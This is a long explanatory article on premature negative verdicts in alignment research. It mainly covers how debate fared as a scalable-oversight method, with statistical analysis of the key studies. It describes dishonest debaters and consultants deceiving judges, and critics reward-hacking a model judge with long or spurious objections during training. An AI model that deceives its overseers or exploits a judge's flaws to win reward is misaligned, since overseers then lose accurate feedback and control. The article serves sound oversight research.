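# Premature negative verdicts in AI alignment research, and approaches that came back

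## What a negative verdict on a method is, and how it can be wrong

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Researchers propose and test methods for reading what a neural network is computing, changing its behaviour by modifying its internals, and letting people supervise systems that know more than they do. Sometimes a disappointing experiment or a persuasive argument convinces researchers that a method does not work, so they abandon it, and some years later another group gets useful results from it with a larger model or a repaired experiment.

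A *negative result* is a finding that a method did not do what an experiment tested, under that experiment's conditions. A *negative verdict* is the broader conclusion that the method is not worth pursuing. A verdict is *premature* if it was stronger than the evidence supported at the time, regardless of what happened to the method later. A *revival* is renewed serious work on a method after a negative verdict, whether or not it succeeds.

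Some verdicts don't start from an experiment. Researchers relied mostly on argument when they rejected oracle AI, the idea of a system that only answers questions. Some left agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, because they thought there was too little time left for it to produce useful results. Most of the other cases concern a handful of experimental methods.

### The methods in brief

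A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its *activations*, from the previous layer's list. The network's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change with every word the model reads. Researchers treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Much of their work assumes that a concept such as negative sentiment corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the point lies further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) find good evidence that this holds for some concepts. The stronger claim that all concepts work this way is false for some models.

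A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. The researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the activations each input produces, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe then sorts new inputs correctly, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output. Many readers took a critique of one use of probes as a critique of all uses.

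*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it writes its answer. The researcher finds a direction, for instance by subtracting the average activations on rude text from the average on polite text, and adds a multiple of this *steering vector* to the activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal, sentiment and political belief among the things that researchers have linked to such directions. Steering has gone in and out of favour several times.

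*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) address a different difficulty. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so a single activation rarely stands for a single concept. An SAE is a small two-layer network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each item will match one concept a person can recognise. The rewriting loses information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers at OpenAI put a 16-million-item dictionary inside GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Opinion on SAEs is unsettled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has the subtitle "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial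 data with known features and found that SAEs recovered 9% of them.

*Attribution* methods estimate how much each part of the input, each internal component or each training example contributed to an output. Many of them use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one number changed very slightly. For an image classifier, the result is a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Some saliency maps failed a well-known set of sanity checks. Researchers later used gradients to search quickly for the internal components that matter.

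*Scalable oversight* covers methods by which a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a stronger AI system. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, and a *judge*, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Experimenters often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, possibly a wrong one, and replies to the judge's questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes another proposal, recursive reward modelling, which gives part of the judging to a hierarchy of learned evaluators with human judgement at its base. Some early experiments with debate left out things the method needs, and newer work such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger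 Models* (2026) is more favourable.

### From an experiment to an abandoned method

When an experiment leads researchers to abandon a method, they usually do so in four steps, which different people may take. First, the experiment yields a result under particular conditions. Second, the experimenters draw a conclusion from it. Third, other researchers, most of whom had no part in the experiment, reach a verdict on the method. Fourth, people move to other projects, and supervisors advise students to do the same.

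Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define a negative result in machine learning as a failure to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A method can therefore work quite well and still produce a negative result, because a simpler alternative, called the *baseline*, worked as well or better.

A team at Google DeepMind took three of the four steps in one document and kept them separate. In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests when the test included kinds of disguise absent from the training data. They announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts this task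 requires, but wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much. Their own change of mind came from several failures on different tasks together with known defects in SAEs. They said they might return to the work if they saw a particularly important and tractable research direction, or real progress on the core defects. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also compared SAEs with simple baselines, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and said outright that they could not rule out uses on other tasks. Neither group concluded that SAEs don't work in general.

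Researchers can also abandon a method without reaching a verdict, which leaves no conclusion for anyone to check. Karl and colleagues observe that researchers may quickly drop a new method that does not beat the best existing one because they do not expect to get it published.

A failed prediction does not by itself show that a hypothesis is wrong. As the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century, a hypothesis makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, about the instruments, the materials and the background conditions, and any of these could be at fault instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in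 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Blaming the set-up is sometimes the right response to a failed test and sometimes a way to avoid bad news, and researchers can't tell which from the failed test alone.

The same dispute arose in the comments on the DeepMind post. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten ordinary probes on this test, so the failure was evidence against a general hope about interpretability more than against SAEs. The DeepMind team acknowledged that it had become less sure that an ideal SAE should have won.

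### How far a null result should move belief

Suppose a researcher gives a method a 0.3 probability of working before running an experiment to test it. The experiment has a 5% false-positive rate, so a useless method will appear to work 5% of the time and produce a *null*, a finding of no effect, the other 95% of the time. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. A study with 40% power misses a working method 60% of the time, and each miss is a *false negative*.

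Bayes' rule gives the probability that the method works after a null. It is the probability that the method works and the study misses it, divided by the total probability of a null:

P(works | null) = (0.3 × 0.60) / (0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 0.21

With 90% power the miss rate drops from 0.60 to 0.10, and the answer changes a good deal:

P(works | null) = (0.3 × 0.10) / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 0.04

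Both abstracts would include the same sentence, that the method brought no significant improvement. After the weaker study, the researcher should still think the method has about a one in five chance of working. After the stronger one, the chance is closer to one in twenty-three, and moving on is sensible unless the method would be very valuable if it worked.

*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same idea as a *Bayes factor*, the number by which the data multiply the odds that there is no effect. Here it is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, for the weaker study and 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, for the stronger. By convention, a Bayes factor of 3 counts as substantial evidence and 10 as strong. If the experiment leaves out something the method needs, a working method will seem to succeed only 5% of the time, as often as a useless one. The Bayes factor is then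 exactly 1, and the researcher who began at 0.3 should still be at 0.3, however many people or examples the study included.

About half of published papers across several other fields wrongly treat a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect, according to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*. Pawel and colleagues re-examined 15 null findings from a large project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project had counted 11 of them as replicated because both the original study and the repeat were non-significant. Both studies gave a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect for only one of the 15. In most of the other pairs, both studies were inconclusive.

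If few ideas in a field are good, most null results will be correct even when the studies have low power. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives an example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At 80% power, the tests miss 20 of the true ones and correctly return a null for 855 of the 900 false ones, so only about 2% of the nulls are mistaken. If the power fell to 30%, the share would rise to roughly 8%. Someone who thinks one alignment proposal in ten is sound can therefore trust most negative results, including those from weak studies. That trust would not be justified for someone who thinks one in two is sound, because after a null at 40% power they should still give the proposal a 39% chance of being sound.

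### Why two nulls can count for less than two

A second null result should further lower the probability that a method works if the two studies' possible errors are independent. Often they aren't, because both groups may use the same small model, the same dataset or the same faulty version of the method.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a test set-up lacks something the method needs, so that it returns a null even if the method works, and that otherwise the test has 90% power. If the probability that the method works again starts at 0.3, one null lowers it to 0.14. A second null from a different set-up, with its own separate 0.3 chance of being flawed, lowers it to 0.06. A second null from the same set-up lowers it only to 0.12, and a third barely lowers it further, because if the method does work, the most likely reason for the repeated nulls is that the set-up can't detect it.

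The philosophers Claveau and Grenier prove a general version of this in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. In their model, an unreliable source always reports in the direction of its bias. Two reports in favour of a hypothesis then confirm it more strongly if the sources' reliability is independent than if the sources are either both reliable or both unreliable, whatever the model's other parameters. Here the hypothesis is that the method does not work, and a null is a report in its favour. Claveau and Grenier also show that testing two different consequences of a hypothesis does not always confirm it more than testing one consequence twice, and they call the wider principle an "exception-prone rule of thumb". When counting nulls, it helps to ask what flaw could have produced all of them.

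### How verdicts fail, and what revivals lead to

Some negative verdicts are wrong from the start because the evidence doesn't support them. The study may have been too small to detect the effect, or the experiment may have left out part of the method, and a careful reader could have noticed. Others are too broad, because the method failed on the task it was tested on and people then dismissed it for tasks nobody had tried. A third group were right at the time but no longer hold, as when a method that failed on small models works on large ones.

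A verdict that no longer holds for newer models is not premature if the researchers limited it to the models they had. If they said the method would never work, they went beyond their evidence, so the verdict was too broad from the start. A verdict can also be premature and correct. A group might abandon a hopeless method because of a study that could not have shown whether it worked, and later events will never expose the mistake.

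Revivals can end in three ways. The method may work for its original purpose. It may work for a different one, in which case the original verdict still holds but the method should not have been abandoned entirely. For example, the DeepMind team found that SAEs did worse than linear probes, but in the same project it found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in its own training data. Or the method may fail again, which strengthens the original verdict only to the extent that the new attempt avoided the weaknesses of the old one.

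Famous revivals are a poor basis for estimating how often negative verdicts are wrong, because they are a selected sample. People write about a dismissed method when it later works, but seldom when someone retries it and it fails again. According to Karl and colleagues, journals and conferences also favour positive results, and the negative ones they publish more often concern established methods than new ones. If three groups separately tried a new method and quietly dropped it, there may be no record of it, so even if they were right, nobody can count it among the verdicts that held.

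## Debate and experiments that left out what the method needs

In 2022 a group at New York University (NYU) published two experiments in which debate did not help people answer questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported that debate did help in a new NYU experiment. The three experiments drew on the same collection of questions and had some researchers in common. The 2023 team let the judge see less, let the debaters argue for longer, and used a different baseline for comparison.

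### Why an opponent should help a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers would train AI systems to win debates against equally capable opponents. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the systems should learn to avoid claims that an opponent can convincingly refute. As Michael and colleagues explain, this assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the original proposal, the judge must also vote against any debater caught lying, so a debater facing a perfect opponent should never lie.

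Debate should help only if the judge lacks something the debaters have, such as a document or the skill to follow a proof. A judge who can find the answer alone has little to gain from the arguments and may be misled by the one for the wrong answer.

The honest debater also needs a turn to reply to a lie and some way of showing the judge who is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a debate about a story the judge has not read. The dishonest debater could make up a different plot, and the judge could not tell which version was real. If software checks quotations against the story and marks the genuine ones, the dishonest debater has to find real sentences that support the wrong answer.

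### Two null results at NYU

Both 2022 experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced each question to the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. For each answer, one of 14 experienced writers they hired wrote an argument of at most 500 characters and picked one to three short snippets from the text to support it. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those defending a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

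The judges were 194 crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could always see the whole story. In some rounds they saw only the story, in others they also saw both sides' snippets, and in the rest they also saw both the snippets and the arguments. They were most accurate with the snippets and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone.

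The timings suggest that the judges hardly used the arguments. The median judge answered in 54 seconds with snippets alone and in 57 seconds with up to 1,000 more characters of argument on the screen. Three seconds is too short to read that much, so the judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. In a later survey, those who reported reading the arguments had done no better than those who reported ignoring them, and a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments. Their mistrust was reasonable, since one of the two arguments on every question defended a wrong answer. The writers had also worked separately, so no one had rebutted the false arguments.

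Parrish and colleagues wrote that their study "is not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness of such a set-up", and suggested that debate might need counter-arguments that point out the other side's mistakes.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that suggestion in a follow-up experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, for which they hired writers to rebut each of the existing arguments. They tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges always had the story and the snippets. On some questions they also read the arguments, gave an answer, then read the counter-arguments and answered again. The payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile unless they were at least 60% sure of an answer, or 75% sure in a stricter version.

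Under the looser scheme, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% without them. They abstained on the rest. The stricter scheme made them more cautious, and they were then wrong about equally often with arguments (13.3%) and without (13.7%). None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues concluded that for reading-comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format", though they thought it might still help in other settings, such as highly technical tasks.

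That conclusion went further than the experiment could support. The judges could read the story themselves, and with five minutes and the key extracts marked, good readers had much of what the debaters had. The comparison group also had the snippets, which writers on both sides had picked to make their case. Finding evidence and showing it to the judge is a large part of a debater's job, and it had raised accuracy in the first experiment. Both experiments measured how much the written arguments added for a judge who already had the evidence. Because they shared this design, the second null result supported a general verdict less than one from a different set-up would have. Sixteen judges is also a small sample.

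### Taking the story away from the judge

Michael and colleagues kept the QuALITY questions but did not let the judge read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. Judges were close to guessing before the debate, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The judge could ask questions and lost a few points for every extra round. The judge also chose when to stop, so a debater could never count on having the last word. The 19 participants both debated and judged, and 12 of them were undergraduates from the university's debate team.

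The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy to represent the worst case of training a model on human ratings, which can teach it to sound right to people who can't check its claims.

Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would turn up about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

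With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 debated badly, and more than a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used, compared with 3% for the human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who did better when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), so they hardly needed an opponent to expose it. Michael and colleagues suggested that current models might not yet argue or deceive well enough for debate to matter, or that they had not put enough work into the prompt.

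The comparison between human debate and human consultancy has two problems. The team collected debates from February 2023 but only developed consultancy in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Their significance test also treats every session as independent, although the same people judged many of them. They ran partial checks for both problems. Because they changed several things at once, their results can't show which change made debate work. They named the open-ended length, the judge's questions and the hidden story as likely causes.

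Later experiments suggest the hidden story mattered most. Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge and used models as debaters. Each debater drafted 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds, and software verified the quotations. Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cut debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change in the accuracy of model judges. Experiments with models have therefore given little support to the first NYU study's guess that debate needs several turns. People arguing with each other might still benefit from more rounds.

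Khan and colleagues also overturned the disappointing result with GPT-4 debaters within months, using a newer version of the model and the selection step. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, because the debater with the correct answer gained more than its opponent. Making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate. This is what one would expect from the original proposal, but Khan and colleagues called it only weak evidence, and it comes from one kind of task.

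### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a document makes the judge less informed, but developers mostly worry about systems that reason better than their supervisors. To test other kinds of gap between judge and debaters, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Most judges were weaker models than the debaters.

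Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but did much less well against judges answering without help. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate clearly beat answering alone, except with the weakest judge. Judges who could read the article still did better than those who followed a debate about it, which fits the null results from 2022. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

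Kenton and colleagues also warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because it forces the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant pick its own answer, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. In a similar version of debate, one debater picked its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges rejected wrong answers much more often in this debate than in consultancy, and accepted right ones slightly less often. Catching wrong answers may matter more for training, since a judge who rewards a mistake teaches the model to repeat it.

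People judging a public controversy fall between these cases, because they already have opinions and some knowledge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half sceptical, and asked them to judge factual claims about it. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell by more than seven points after talking to a consultant. Sceptics improved under both methods, and debate's 4.7-point advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Debate seems to have done more to stop people abandoning correct beliefs than to correct sceptics.

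*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes more exactly when debate works with no information hidden from the judge. Its experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model, the proposer, gives an answer, a critic from the same model agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic, so no model has to lie, which removes the handicap that Kenton and colleagues had worried about.

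Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, rose by 7 to 16 points in those three pairs, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without testing them. Removing the rebuttals changed nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique.

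Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiments can't show whether both are necessary. But a team can measure whether the critic outperforms the judge before running a debate, so that comparison would be a natural test for deciding when to reopen the question.

The most recent large study with human judges found that people gained more from debate than models did. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The claims concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The team arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) but was effectively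 unchanged with consultancy, going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The 16-point gain overstates the difference between the methods, because people in the debate condition started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. They finished about nine points above the consultancy group, but their final score of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the change from 50.56% to 58.43% had a p-value of 1.0 and doesn't support that claim.

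Results for model judges were mixed. When the team gave the models no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not quite significant. Both models were already right about 85% of the time, so they needed much less help than the human judges did. That may explain part of the difference between people and models, but it can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 got worse.

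### Training models to debate

All these experiments had models or people debate without training the models to win. The original proposal was about training, and a flaw in the judge is most dangerous during training because a model rewarded by a judge will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is called *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge's verdicts provide the rewards. The judge here was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who tried to persuade the judge that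 the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward went up when the solver's went down. The team used the correct answers only for measurement.

Without debate, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less often. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The team considered the stability more important than the two-point gain, because on real tasks with no known answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

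Some of that stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The difference in peak accuracy is harder to explain this way.

Debate also created a new opportunity for reward hacking. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The team then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but they admit that a short critique may leave out explanations the judge needs.

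Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with less encouraging results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. They blame the set-up, because the model could already solve most of the problems and Wells and colleagues had to weaken it artificially by shortening its private reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Kenton and colleagues' own runs without a word limit failed in much the same way, so the two teams agree that an unrestricted critic will exploit the judge but disagree about whether a well-balanced debate can prevent it.

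### Whether the 2022 verdict was wrong or only narrow

In the 2022 experiments, people who could read the story and see both sides' extracts gained nothing from also reading the arguments. Michael and colleagues did not overturn this result, because they never showed judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. Their debates might have worked largely because two opponents brought out better evidence than one consultant did.

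The broader conclusion, that debate does not help with reading comprehension, was wrong. Debate clearly helped on the same type of question once the judge could not read the story. Anyone who knew the 2018 argument, that debate should help when the debaters know more or reason better than the judge, could have seen the weakness in 2022. The hired writers had no obvious edge in reasoning, and giving the judges the story and the key extracts removed much of the writers' edge in knowledge. The conclusion was premature by the definition used here, but it did little harm. The NYU group was already piloting its new design in the autumn of 2022, a few months after publishing the first null result, so it had treated the failure as a problem with the experiment.

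A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the early pessimism was closer to the truth. If the judge can't see a document, two debaters who have read it are almost certain to be useful, and their success may show only that they are good at finding quotations. When nothing is hidden, debate often has little or no advantage over a judge working alone. Comparing debate with consultancy made it look better than it was, because consultancy forced the only expert to lie half the time. Researchers who keep changing an experiment after it fails will eventually find a version that succeeds.

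The newer studies address some of these problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did not hide information or require debaters to lie, and debate still helped the more capable pairs. The DeepMind training study compared debate with the kind of training developers might otherwise use. But both studies used problems with checkable answers, where developers need debate least.

The sceptic can also argue that competition is the wrong format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which two models look for the exact point where they disagree, and either can change its mind. On expert-level questions with no hidden text, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% after a standard debate. One model starts with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, so 49.2%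 is about what the judges would have scored by picking a side at random. However, the comparison assumes that both models are sincerely trying to find the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei designed debate for systems that might not be, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is also vulnerable to a dishonest model.

The most serious doubt is whether an honest debater can always answer a lie. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps, and that the opponent could be sure the conclusion was false without being able to say which step was wrong. Michael and colleagues saw little of this, but their debaters argued about short stories, where a single quotation can settle the matter. They also warned that their dishonest debaters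 may have missed the best strategies or given up too easily. The model debaters in the later studies have a similar limitation, since most had training that encourages honesty, so they may lie less skilfully than a deceptive system would.

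## Sample size in human studies of oversight

Michael and colleagues based their case for debate on 250 sessions with human experts. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, with a reported p-value of 0.04. Readers soon disagreed about whether this result supported debate or rested on too little data to mean anything. The 2022 experiments, by contrast, may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Both questions depend on how large an effect must be for a study of a given size to detect it reliably.

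### How many sessions a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real effect. Card and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that it depends on the test, the significance threshold, the true effect size, the variance and the sample size. They found evidence that underpowered experiments are widespread in language-processing research. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which describes a toolkit for comparing language systems, reports that researchers in that field rarely calculate power, although doing so is standard in psychology and clinical trials.

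To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of sessions needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For 90% power it would be 1.28. With the rates from the 2023 study:

n = 7.85 × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.10² ≈ 257

The study would have needed about 257 debates and 257 consultancies, roughly twice as many sessions as it had. If the true gap were five points, say 84% against 79%, it would have needed about 940 of each. The sample size formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed.

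The same approximation gives the study's power at its actual sample size. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between repetitions of the study, is √(0.84 × 0.16/154 + 0.74 × 0.26/96), or about 0.054. A true gap of ten points is 1.86 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed for significance. If debate really were ten points better, an identical study would find a significant difference about 46% of the time.

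The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, it is between 14 and 15 percentage points, so if judges are right in 74% of consultancies, they would have to be right in about 88% of debates for the study to detect the difference with that power.

Low power also distorts significant results. If the true gap were five points, the study would find a significant advantage for debate only about 16% of the time, and only when chance had pushed the observed gap up to ten points or more. The average significant result would be about 13 points, more than two and a half times the true gap. A small study that reports a significant effect is therefore likely to have overestimated it, and a follow-up planned around the published number will probably be too small as well.

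### The dispute over the 2023 result

In a forum discussion of the 2023 paper, one sceptical commenter said the headline result "sure does sound like nothingsauce". The study tested debate and consultancy with both people and GPT-4 as the experts, and across these four settings the only significant difference in accuracy was between human debate and human consultancy. The sceptic had not checked whether the p-value of 0.04 allowed for multiple tests, and thought academic incentives would have led the team to present any result as promising. Another commenter pointed out that some of the same researchers had already published two papers with "does not help" in the title.

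The lead author replied that he considered the result positive. The team had expected human debate and human consultancy to differ and treated this as its main comparison, so it did not correct for the other comparisons. He wished they had more data, but each human debate took about two person-hours, and training and motivating the participants was a lot of work. He also thought the experiment gave debate only a small advantage, because the debaters' expertise came from reading a story that takes about half an hour. Consultancy was also a fairly strong baseline, since a persistent judge could question the consultant for as long as they liked.

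Four settings allow six pairwise comparisons, and the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, multiplying the p-value by six, would raise it from 0.04 to 0.24. If the team chose one comparison in advance, no correction is needed. Pre-registration, meaning publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results, lets outsiders check whether the team did so without relying on the researchers' memory.

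The result was also fragile. The published figures are consistent with 130 correct judgments in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. A standard two-sided test on those counts gives p = 0.043. If one more debate judge had chosen the wrong answer, p would have been 0.059. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about zero to 21 percentage points.

The sceptic was right that the study gives little evidence about how much debate helps. "Nothingsauce" is harder to defend, because the direction of the effect fits the theory, and Khan and colleagues later found the same ten-point gap with human judges and model debaters. The claim that spin was inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the two null results the group had published.

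Sample size does not explain why the group's results changed between 2022 and 2023. The first null result came from a study by Parrish and colleagues with 194 judges, whereas the 2023 study had 19 participants in all. The second study by Parrish and colleagues had only 16 judges, but they were slightly less accurate with the arguments than without them. Repeating either Parrish study with more people would have given a more precise estimate of how little the arguments helped judges who already had the story.

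### Many judgments from few people

The formula assumes that every session is independent. But a careful judge will tend to be right repeatedly, and an ambiguous story will tend to mislead everyone who gets a question about it. Statisticians call this *clustering*. If each person makes m judgments, all in the same condition, the usual correction is to divide the total number of judgments by the *design effect*:

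design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person makes 48 judgments and the correlation between two judgments by the same person (ρ) is only 0.05, the design effect is 3.35, so 5,000 judgments carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Recruiting more people therefore adds more information than collecting more judgments from the same people.

In the 2023 study, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. The other judges were right in about 94 of 118, or 80%. Dropping the best judges after seeing the results would be unfair, but these two clearly raised the overall accuracy by several points. The debates were also clustered by story, with nearly three per story on average. Michael and colleagues checked whether some stories or questions were consistently easier and found no clear sign of it. They also fitted a model that allows each judge a different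 level of skill, and the difference between debate and consultancy remained statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0487. This eases the concern about judges, but the result is still as close to the significance threshold as before.

In a *within-person design*, every judge works in both conditions. Differences in skill largely cancel out because the researcher compares each person with themselves, so the study can need far fewer people. In oversight research, however, someone who has judged one debate about a story knows too much to judge another about the same story, so each participant in the 2023 study could judge only one question per story. People also get better with practice and may carry habits from one condition into the next. Carro and colleagues avoided these problems by showing each participant a single debate, but they had to recruit about 690 people, of whom they kept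 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

### Null results misread in both directions

Carro and colleagues calculated before the experiment that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized interaction between session type and people's prior beliefs. Their individual comparisons used 80 to 92 people, a small number for judging small changes in accuracy. Two of these comparisons had a p-value of 1.0, and the researchers interpreted one as evidence of success and the other as evidence of failure.

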